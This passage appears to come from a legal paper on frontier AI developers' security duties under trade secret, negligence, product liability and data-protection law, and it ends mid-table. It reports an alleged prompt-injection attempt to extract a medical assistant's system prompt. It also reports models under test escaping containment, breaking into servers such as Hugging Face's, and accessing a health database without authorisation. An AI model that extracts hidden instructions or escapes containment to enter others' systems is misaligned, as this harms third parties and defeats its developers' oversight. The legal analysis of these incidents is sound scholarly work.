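- an alert if someone's account logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another
- restricted access to the most sensitive files
- confidentiality terms in every employment contract, and regular training

Ding had got around the badge records by asking a colleague to scan the badge in California while Ding was in China.

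The defence challenged these measures. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. That is hard to reconcile with the indictment's claim that Google limited access to staff whose jobs required it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), some documents carried no confidentiality notice and some of the information was already public in patents. One of the lawyers said of Google's labels that "no one seemed to know what the system was."

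On January 29, 2026, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. It had to mark which documents were stolen trade secrets, and according to a defence motion reported in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), it found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets unproved. That count doesn't show whether the jurors thought Google guarded those documents too loosely, thought the patents had given their contents away, or had some other reason.

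Judge Vince Chhabria later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft convictions stand. In September 2026 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

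A developer could satisfy trade secret law and still fall well short of the security its most valuable files need. A former Google engineer's theft convictions could survive only if Google's measures had been reasonable for at least some of the files, even though he had moved confidential files out of the company for about a year before anyone noticed. In one sense, then, the ruling does exonerate Google's security, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* includes the remark that it "does not exonerate Google's security posture". RAND's scale places insiders at SL3, and it is hard to see how a company could claim to withstand them after such a theft.

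### The rival that hired the engineer

The dispute between xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and OpenAI attracted more attention but is less informative about security. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer on its Grok models, and a month later it sued OpenAI, which had been recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that the complaint did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI and relied on the fact that eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026). xAI then filed a new complaint about a presentation Li had given during the hiring process.

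In June, Judge Lin dismissed that version, this time for good, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. Asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring, and xAI alleged no facts showing that OpenAI had asked for anything secret or that the interviewers should have recognised a trade secret. Merely receiving a secret would not have been enough even if the interviewers had recognised it, because courts read "acquisition" under the DTSA to require active conduct.

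Neither dismissal rested on weak protection at xAI, though one detail of the June order is relevant to it. xAI relied on the word "confidential" on the first page of Li's slides. The judge replied that Li might never have shown that page, that the word could have referred to Li's own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, and that confidential information isn't always a trade secret. In an earlier case, by contrast, the biotechnology company Genentech had put its own name and "Internal Only" on the report that reached a rival. A label is usually evidence that the owner took care, and it can also put the recipient on notice, but only if it identifies the owner.

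xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. If it wins there, it will face the problem described in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary: it would have to prove that OpenAI used the stolen methods, and a finished model doesn't readily show how its makers trained it. For a developer, this is a practical argument for stopping leaks early. Once an engineer has carried a training method to a competitor, the owner may have nobody worth suing except the engineer.

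### A secret the model can give away

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025, accusing Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie of trying to trick the assistant into revealing its system prompt. One query allegedly followed a question about an antibiotic with a request for the "pr0mpt", misspelled with a zero. This technique, prompt injection, uses ordinary-looking text to override a model's instructions. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) compares it to the truth serum in old spy films.

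Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret. According to Perko's *Defending the Algorithm*, it also argued that putting questions to a public website was lawful reverse engineering. The court never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing separately over similar allegations, bought Pathway, and in October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the entire Pathway suit. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and said it would pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity.

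*Du Pont* would have helped both sides. Mullie's alleged trick resembles the Christophers' flight because both were underhand ways, short of breaking in, to see what the owner had tried to hide. But the Fifth Circuit excused DuPont because the company couldn't reasonably have guarded against the method. By 2025 prompt injection was a well-known problem, and a company worried about it could keep valuable material out of the prompt at little expense. Perko advises that terms of use alone may not be enough, and that companies should add access controls, limits on query rates, and logs. An owner without those measures might have trouble persuading a court that it was the victim of an unanticipated kind of espionage.

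### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is harder to fit into trade secret law, because the copier may never learn the secret. A developer that sued would have to identify what the copier took. It couldn't claim the weights, which never left its servers, or individual answers, which aren't secret because it sells them to anyone with an account. It might claim the hidden reasoning behind the answers, if the copier extracted it, or the pattern of behaviour that emerges from millions of answers.

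*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) gives some support to the last idea. The defendants had used a bot to copy more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look up a quote for free. The Eleventh Circuit held that even though each quote was public, taking so many with a bot might still be improper, since no human visitor could have done it. An AI developer could make the same argument about a rival that sends millions of queries through fake accounts. But copying enough quotes reproduced part of the database that Compulife claimed as its secret, whereas distillation reproduces some of what a model can do without reproducing its weights.

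The copier would reply that the DTSA expressly excludes reverse engineering from improper means. The EU directive also lets people observe, study and test a product that is available to the public. The developer would then have to argue that the copier used deception, such as false names on accounts, or broke the developer's terms of use, which typically forbid customers to train competing models. But a breach of contract is not automatically a breach of secrecy, and the promise missing in *Turret Labs* was a promise of confidentiality.

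The Ninth Circuit's July 2026 decision in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC*, a dispute between two makers of industrial equipment, makes trade secret suits a little harder to win in California, where several frontier developers are based. Employees who left Comet for XP Power had taken thousands of confidential documents, and XP Power had complete designs for a product line in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the court threw out the award and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors that the defendant must prove the information was readily ascertainable. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026) explains that under the DTSA the owner must prove that it was not. An AI developer would therefore have to show that outsiders couldn't readily learn its secret by proper means, which could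 be difficult because its business is answering outsiders' questions.

A developer could guard against distillation by checking who its customers are, limiting the volume of queries, watching for suspicious patterns and hiding the model's reasoning. These precautions are sensible whether or not a court would count them as reasonable measures. A developer would also struggle to claim that it did not anticipate large-scale distillation after three US security agencies warned about it in September 2026.

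### A condition of suing, or a duty to be secure?

The case for treating trade secret law as a security rule is that a careless owner loses its rights. A frontier developer may want to defend information worth billions of dollars in court, where it must prove what it did to protect that information. It therefore has good reason to write confidentiality agreements, sort files by sensitivity, restrict access and keep logs before anything goes wrong. Carelessness can also weaken a criminal case, since prosecutors must prove the same measures. The Ding defence shows that a defendant's lawyers can exploit a sloppy labelling system.

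Only a defendant accused of taking the secret raises the owner's carelessness, and the benefit goes to that defendant. If the owner doesn't sue and prosecutors don't charge anyone, no court looks at the owner's security. The owner may also give up the secret at any time, and trade secret law doesn't penalize a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. The reasonable measures requirement is therefore hard to read as a duty to keep dangerous information safe, since a company can escape it by giving the information away.

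Trade secret law also gives developers the least incentive to defend against the most capable attackers. A developer can sue a former employee or a competitor in San Francisco, but it has little prospect of recovering anything from a foreign intelligence service, so the risk of losing that claim shouldn't influence its security spending much. And the case law doesn't require a company to be able to stop such an attacker. An SL4 operation by a leading state agency is close to the unpreventable espionage that the Fifth Circuit said owners need not guard against.

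Trade secret law is also a poor fit for this purpose because it considers the owner's losses rather than the public's. The control in the earlier invented example costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and strangers another $9 billion. The control would then save the developer an expected $30 million a year, and everyone, including the developer, $300 million. A jury weighing harm to the public could find the developer negligent for leaving it out. But *Rockwell* compares the cost of secrecy with its benefit to the owner, and on that comparison leaving the control out looks like a sensible business decision. Courts don't do these sums, but they do weigh precautions against what the secret is worth to its owner.

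Trade secret law gives no remedy to a person injured by a stolen model, however poor the developer's security was. The developer can recover damages from the thief and need not share them with the injured person. Trade secrecy may also harm outsiders because developers can cite it when they redact their safety disclosures. At best, the developer's trade secret suit could give the injured person useful evidence. A developer that has told one court that its weights are worth billions, and that it knew who wanted to steal them, will find it hard to argue in another that the theft was unforeseeable.

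## Negligence when stolen models or escaped agents harm strangers

Trade secret law offers no remedy to someone injured by a stolen model, who would probably have to sue the developer for negligence. Two hypothetical cases show how far such a suit could succeed.

In one scenario, an intruder copies a model's weights from a developer with loose access controls. A year later, a criminal gang uses the copy to attack a hospital's computers. The attack ruins some equipment, and a patient dies. In another, a model under test finds a gap in its containment and breaks into another company's servers, though nobody told it to.

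In either case the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and a kind of harm that courts compensate. Breach raises the same problems of custom, cost and hindsight as any dispute over precautions. In the theft case the parties would argue about who could copy the weights, and in the escape case about how well the developer isolated the test and how closely it watched. Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that OpenAI used few safeguards in the test behind the July 2026 break-ins and didn't realise for nearly a week that it had caused the one at Hugging Face. Evidence like that would help a plaintiff prove breach. Duty, causation and compensable harm are harder to prove, and the difficulties differ between the two cases.

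### Duty when somebody else commits the crime

Choi notes that people generally owe no duty to stop others from committing crimes. Exceptions include those who have custody of the criminal, as a prison does, and those who have actively increased the danger.

The Restatements set out these rules most fully. They are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts often follow them but don't have to. Under the Second Restatement, a person can be negligent for exposing others to an unreasonable risk of crime that the person should have recognised. The Third Restatement starts from the broader rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. Conduct can also be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Courts may still refuse to recognise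 a duty for a whole class of cases on policy grounds.

A developer whose model was stolen would argue that it was a victim too, and courts have often been reluctant to make people pay for what thieves do with their property. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court found that a car owner who had left the key in the ignition owed no duty to someone hurt by the thief's bad driving. *Richardson v. Ham*, decided a year later, involved a bulldozer that its owners had left unlocked on a mesa in San Diego. Some young men started it, couldn't stop it and abandoned it while it was still moving. The same court found that the owners did owe a duty to protect strangers, because a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous and people were likely to meddle with it.

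Model weights seem closer to the bulldozer than to a car. They could do far more damage than a car, thieves badly want them, and basic security costs little compared with training. But the young men in San Diego were joyriders who hurt people by accident, while a gang that uses stolen weights to attack a hospital intends harm. Courts have disagreed more about whether owners are liable for deliberate crimes.

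Courts have reached different results when victims of terrorism sued companies for negligence. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), the Tenth Circuit rejected a suit by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against the maker of the ammonium nitrate in the bomb, largely because the bombers' crime broke the causal link between the company and the deaths. In 2003, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines and airport security companies by people harmed on the ground in the September 11 attacks. The airlines had argued that they owed a duty only to their passengers. The second ruling fits the theft of model weights better because a developer's access controls, like airport security checks, are meant to keep attackers out. The chemical company had sold an ordinary commercial product.

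The answer may also depend on the state. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that states have taken very different approaches to suits against gun makers over mass shootings, and that some courts have shielded the makers partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. They find it plausible that developers should have a duty to secure the weights of high-risk models, but list this among questions for further research. Kierans and colleagues go further, pointing to the nuclear industry, where operators stay liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. This precedent is useful for lawmakers but carries less weight in an ordinary negligence suit, because Congress wrote a special liability scheme for the nuclear industry.

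Courts can treat a victim's distance and the foreseeability of the harm as questions of duty or of causation, and the choice can affect whether a case reaches a jury. A judge decides whether a duty exists and can end the case before the plaintiff has seen any of the developer's records. A jury usually decides the other elements, including causation. Choi expects some courts to find that developers owe no duty to distant victims they couldn't have foreseen, and others to treat the issue as one of causation.

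The escape case has none of these difficulties. The developer switched on the software that broke in, so the suit is about the developer's own conduct. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a very similar example, in which researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which gets through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They think the company could be liable under existing law, and it is hard to find anyone who disagrees.

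### Causation, link by link

The injured person must show that the harm would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. When a model escapes, the developer's own logs may provide that proof. Finding out whom to sue is harder. Reuters reported that OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, and a smaller victim might never trace an intruder back to its developer.

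The theft case has a longer chain. The patient's family would have to show that:

1. reasonable security would have stopped this thief
2. the gang used this developer's model
3. the attack would have failed without it

Under the Hand formula, a low-cost precaution can make breach easy to prove even when causation is hard to prove at the first link, the theft itself. The control that costs $50 million a year cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. If a theft happens without it, there is a 60% chance that the control would have prevented that theft, which is just enough because a plaintiff needs more than 50%. The $5 million measure cuts the chance from 5% to 4%, so it would have prevented only one theft in five. Leaving it out was plainly negligent, because it would have saved twice its cost, but on those figures alone the family could not show that leaving it out caused the theft.

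Later links in the causal chain weaken the claim further. If there is a 60% chance that the expensive control would have stopped the thief, and a 70% chance that the gang would have failed without the model, the combined chance is 42%. Jurors don't multiply like this, and a good plaintiff's lawyer would replace the averages with evidence about the actual theft. If the records show that the thief used a former employee's account that should have been closed, it no longer matters how often closing accounts prevents thefts in general. Such evidence depends on the developer having kept good logs.

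The second link is hard to establish because an attack doesn't identify the model that helped with it. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Tracing the model is harder with stolen weights than with misuse of a commercial service, because the thief runs the copy on other machines and the developer has no record of what it was asked to do.

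Courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly in the plaintiff's direction and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him, so the California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman seek damages from makers of a harmful drug in proportion to their market shares, because she couldn't identify which company had made the pills her mother took. Neither case would help much here, because both hunters had been careless and the companies had all made the same drug, but a developer whose weights never leaked has done nothing wrong. The *Summers* approach might apply if two developers had both carelessly lost their weights and the attack clearly used one of the two models.

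The third link gets weaker with time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year or so, which makes it available to many more people. The developer would argue that by the time of the attack on the hospital, the gang could have downloaded a model just as good. The family would answer that the stolen model made the attack possible on that day. To settle this, someone would have to test both models on the same task.

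Even if all three links hold, the defendant can argue that the gang's crime was an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation. Lawyers call this question proximate cause, and it concerns fairness more than fact. Under the Third Restatement, a careless person is liable for the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. Developers should guard model weights because thieves might use them to hurt people, so an attack with the stolen model is the kind of harm that the precautions should have prevented. If the thief had run over a pedestrian while driving away with the hard drive, the developer would not be liable for that injury.

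Van der Merwe and colleagues also describe a modern trend in which misuse by a third party breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant couldn't foresee it. Developers would struggle to argue that they couldn't. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that its most capable models could give malicious people useful help towards dangerous weapons, and that its safeguards might fail. But judges have some freedom in deciding what is foreseeable, and sometimes call a harm unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to hold the defendant liable for it.

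A developer would have two better arguments. Choi thinks unforeseeability is more convincing when someone else has retrained a model and it behaves very differently. A long enough gap in time can also break the chain of causation. It is predictable that a thief would train away a model's refusals, but if the thief spent a year teaching the model to attack hospital equipment, the developer could fairly say that part of the danger was new.

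A developer can't make that argument when the model escapes. Choi finds it unpersuasive to treat the AI as an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls and exactly how the harm happened doesn't matter. California has also barred that defence by statute.

### Harm that courts will compensate

The patient's family and the hospital could recover damages for the death and the ruined equipment. Negligence law was built around bodily injury and property damage, and it also covers the lost wages and medical bills that result from them. Recovery for purely financial harm is much more limited under the economic loss rule.

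The California Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A well at a gas storage site outside Los Angeles had leaked for months, and thousands of residents moved out temporarily. Local businesses lost customers and sued. The court held that the gas company owed them no duty to prevent purely economic losses, since there was no sensible way to decide which businesses were close enough to recover. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy that loses trade while the hospital is closed has no claim against the developer.

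The rule causes more trouble when a model escapes. A company whose servers a model has entered may have to pay investigators, rebuild systems and reassure customers, even though every machine still works. Courts disagree about whether lost or corrupted data count as damaged property. Porcaro describes the reported loss of data in the July break-ins as fairly harmless, since the model took answers to a test of hacking skill. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed by four nonprofits in November 2026, lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. All of these incidents are serious, but it is not clear that any of them physically damaged anything.

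The family in the theft case has a compensable injury but may be unable to prove much else, while the company in the escape case can prove nearly everything except such an injury.

The economic loss rule does not always bar recovery. Choi reports that a minority of courts allow recovery if they can limit it in an identifiable way, and that many courts have relaxed the rule for data breaches. The hacked company would have a good argument for similar treatment, because the usual concern about economic loss is that one accident could produce endless claimants, and here there is one obvious claimant whose system the developer's software entered.

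If thieves copy the weights and no visible harm follows, nobody outside the developer has a negligence claim. Choi compares this to a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The driver may get a ticket but has not committed negligence, because risky conduct alone isn't enough. Suppose a hospital hears of the theft and spends $2 million strengthening its network. The developer's carelessness has cost the hospital money, but the hospital has not suffered the kind of injury the law recognises, and the economic loss rule would usually defeat its claim. It would have a much stronger claim if it did nothing and was then attacked.

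### Is negligence the right tool?

Van der Merwe and colleagues hold that negligence law already covers careless storage and release. They think it adapts to new technology faster than regulation and is harder for an industry to capture, since lobbying fifty states' courts is more work than lobbying one agency. Still, they would prefer regulation if they had to choose. They acknowledge that a final judgment can take years or decades, and that courts produce few precedents because most claims settle, but they argue that the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself make a company more careful.

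They also describe a problem like the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. Liability affects a company's decisions through its own estimate of risk, so the companies that release most eagerly may be the ones that most underrate the danger. Similarly, a developer that wrongly believes its network is impenetrable would see little reason to spend more on security, and the threat of a lawsuit would not correct that belief. Required precautions would apply whatever the developer believed.

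Most legal scholars who write about AI liability dislike negligence, but Ramakrishnan argues for extending it because no other tort is broad enough to cover both poor weight security and models that a company uses only internally. Product liability fits both cases poorly, because a stolen model may have no defect and a model still being tested has no buyer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to include financial or emotional injury when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft or deceit. This would give a hacked company a claim it now lacks.

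The proposal covers only conduct that the law already treats as wrong in a person. Liability could still be very large, because a single model might deceive or rob millions of people, but a company that employs a thief usually can't avoid liability on the ground that the thief had too many victims. The proposal would do less for people harmed through stolen weights, whose main problem is proving what happened. It also depends on judges changing the law case by case, and few cases in this field reach judgment.

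Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate at all if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents harm third parties. Porcaro's answer is strict liability for abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the damage, however careful they were. To qualify under the Third Restatement, an activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Porcaro argues that developers describe their own models in similar terms, as increasingly able to break into computers and as having guardrails that are bound to be imperfect. Under Porcaro's proposal, a victim might recover full damages from either the company hosting the model or the one using it.

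Under strict liability, juries would not have to decide what counts as good containment. Developers would also be less afraid to write down the risks they find, because their liability would not depend on whether they had been careless.

Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage, while most escapes so far have involved data and money, but says that courts could extend it to cyberattacks with physical effects, or that state legislatures could act. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivable that frontier development would qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large, but they warn that courts rarely add to the activities the doctrine covers. They also worry that applying it would discourage useful work, because developers would be liable for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefits.

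Choi's objection is more theoretical. Strict liability makes sense if the defendant knows better than anyone how to prevent the harm, because it gives the defendant a reason to use that knowledge. If developers don't know how to make models safe at a reasonable cost, strict liability is only a penalty. Porcaro would say that a stiff penalty gets companies to invent better safeguards. On weight theft, at least, Choi's condition seems partly met. Developers know how to keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined state, and in the case of a state the penalty would work mainly as a tax on building dangerous models.

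The closest precedent for strict liability after a theft involves explosives. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves stole from an explosives store near Anchorage and then blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings over a wide area. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the store strictly liable and did not accept the thieves' crime as an excuse. A plaintiff suing over stolen model weights would cite the case. The developer would answer that the explosives went off where the companies had put them, while stolen weights do their damage somewhere else. It would add that courts usually refuse strict liability for dangerous objects that have left the defendant's possession. But most of those refusals concern things the defendant sold, and a developer doesn't choose to part with stolen weights.

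Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to govern frontier AI development, partly because AI is a platform technology. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company because the fraudster used a telephone, and in Ball's view a developer shouldn't answer for everything people do with general-purpose intelligence, which could foreseeably do almost anything. Ball also expects plaintiffs to pursue whichever company has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese agent product that ran partly on Anthropic's models. If it had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however little it had to do with the harm. Judges and jurors with no expertise would then set the first real standards for AI, in whatever order the cases happened to arrive. Tort law is also an inefficient way to compensate victims, who receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85%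 in the US compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

These are good arguments about customers who misuse a model, which is Ball's subject, but they apply much less to security. Ball accepts that OpenAI could and probably should be liable if one of its models got out of a secure test and began defrauding people. The electricity analogy also supports a security duty, because Ball notes that a power company can be liable when its badly maintained lines start a fire. A developer that leaves its weights exposed resembles that company more than one whose customer misused the electricity. The point about rich defendants does apply to theft, because the gang will have vanished or have no money, and a jury that wants to help the patient's family will find only the developer able to pay.

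Ball would let developers opt in to certification by licensed private bodies in exchange for protection from tort claims over misuse by customers. That protection would not obviously extend to harm done with stolen weights, since a thief isn't a customer, although the certifiers could check a developer's security. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of conditional shields like this. A company that is immune once it meets the standard has less reason to exceed it, which could freeze safety practices while they are still immature.

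### Who could pay

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. If a security control cuts the annual risk of a theft that would cause $1 trillion of harm by three percentage points, society should be willing to spend up to $30 billion a year on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. If that were all the company could lose, the control would be worth at most $3.9 billion a year to it. The true figure would be higher because a ruinous judgment would also wipe out the value of the business, although the cash is largely committed already, with roughly $800 billion promised for computing power. The limit hardly matters for a company of this size in smaller disasters, but it weakens deterrence for a start-up at much lower levels of harm.

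Insurance would normally fill some of the gap. In October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. The company warned that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. An amended version in November repeated the warning about the industry. Insurance has also fallen short for much smaller sums, so these warnings reflect more than companies' incentive to list frightening possibilities because investors can sue over risks they weren't told about. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic's insurance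 did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised some partners or customers unlimited compensation for certain claims. The policy briefing site EconoFact cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

Insurers lack the loss records they need to price this risk. The news site Semafor compares the situation with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily and then adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and improving their models. Some insurers are now excluding AI risks from ordinary policies, while a few specialists and start-ups offer dedicated cover, according to Trout, who works for one of the start-ups. If the market matures, it could improve security directly, since insurers can charge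 more to developers with poor access controls, and a premium is a more predictable cost than a lawsuit that may never come. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention this possibility but add that insurers' ability to police their customers may be overstated.

When private insurance runs out, a legislature can step in, as Congress did for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to carry insurance and caps the industry's liability, according to Kierans and colleagues, at the maximum cover available. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes a similar federal backstop for AI catastrophes. Victims of a large accident would be paid sooner and more reliably than if they had to bankrupt a company first. However, developers would have less incentive to prevent harm, because they would pay nothing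 for damage above the cap. A backstop for weight theft would therefore need to include security requirements.

### The new European rule

The European Union imposes liability without fault for defective products, and its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this to software. The directive replaces a 1985 law. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Models released earlier stay under the old rules.

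DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) explains that a developer of AI systems counts as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* adds that a product is presumed defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements.

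Several of the Directive's rules address problems that would defeat an American claim. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer also can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party who contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the product. The EU had planned a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but, as Kierans and colleagues note, it abandoned that proposal in early 2025. Each country's own law still governs ordinary negligence claims.

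The Directive covers a narrower range of harm. Only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. They cannot claim for property they used only for professional purposes, or for data they used even partly for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) summarizes the Directive as making companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The patient's family could therefore sue under it, but the hospital with the ruined equipment and the company with the hacked servers could not.

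The family would still have to show a defect. The stolen model may have worked as its maker intended, while the security of the building or network that held it failed. A court would have to read the safety that the public may expect from a product very broadly to include how the developer stored it. The Directive also exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and a developer would rely on that exemption if thieves took an unreleased model or a model escaped during a test.

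## Duties to protect personal data

Data-protection law applies earlier than negligence law and the EU's new product rules, which offer little protection until someone has been hurt or something has been damaged. A European regulator can act against a company with weak security before any data has leaked. In California, the theft of certain kinds of data can entitle each affected person to damages within a fixed range. Frontier developers hold a lot of personal data, including payment records and conversations about users' health, employers and marriages.

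### Europe's standard

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. Article 32 requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk". This duty applies to the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and to any processor that handles the data on its behalf. Both must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the kind of processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Article 32 lists encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing as measures to use where appropriate.

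The Hand formula also uses cost, likelihood and severity. For data protection duties, the relevant harm is harm to individuals, not the company's own losses.

The leading ruling on Article 32 of the GDPR arose from a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had published data on more than 6 million people. Several hundred of them sued, including VB, who sought 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. According to the journal note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), the resulting judgment was the CJEU's first specifically on those requirements.

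In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR requires companies to manage risk, not eliminate it, and to be able to show that their measures were appropriate. They could never show this if every successful attack proved the measures inadequate. But the company bears the burden of proof, even when the victim sues.

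A national court must first identify the risks of a breach and what a breach could do to people, then decide whether the company's security measures suited those risks. It must look at how the company applied the measures and what effect they had, not only at what the company intended. An expert's report can help, but a court can't always require one or treat it as conclusive.

The hacked agency had argued that it couldn't be liable for an attack by outsiders. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), explains that a company may still have to compensate victims of a hack unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage. Victims' fear that their data will be misused can also count as damage if the national court finds the fear well founded.

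A European user suing over leaked conversations must show an injury but doesn't have to discover which security control was missing. The developer has to produce its tests, logs and risk assessments, and one that kept no records would struggle. This gives developers a reason to document their security, whereas under American negligence law an internal memo about weak security mostly helps the plaintiff.

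### Fines, with or without a leak

Article 83 of the GDPR lets regulators fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating Article 32. The limit doubles to €20 million or 4% for violating the GDPR's basic principles, which include the Article 5 duty to keep personal data secure. A regulator that bases its case on both articles can therefore seek the higher limit for essentially the same lapse. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the two limits would be €400 million and €800 million. When setting a fine, regulators must consider whether the company was negligent, how many people the violation affected and how well the company cooperated.

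Regulators can enforce the GDPR even if no data has been stolen. In September 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords unencrypted on its internal systems, although there was no evidence that anyone had misused them. Regulators can also order a company to change its practices or stop processing data, so the GDPR is one of the few existing laws that could force a developer to improve its security before a breach.

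After a breach, the company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the risk to the people affected is high, the company must also tell them, unless encryption or a similar measure has made the data unreadable to the thief.

### What a leak costs in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people sue over some data breaches if the theft or disclosure resulted from a company's violation of its duty to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices appropriate to the nature of the information" (*Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.150*). Each person can claim actual damages or a set amount, whichever is greater. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) puts that amount at $107 to $799 per incident since January 2025. *CCPA Penalties and Fines*, a guide by the compliance vendor Clym, lists the same range for 2026 and gives January 2027 as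 the expected date of the next inflation adjustment.

The table shows what a developer could owe if its poor security exposed the Social Security numbers of 40,000 Californians. The figure for the regulator's maximum penalty comes from Orrick (2024), a law firm.

| Who collects | Amount per person | Total for 40,000 people |
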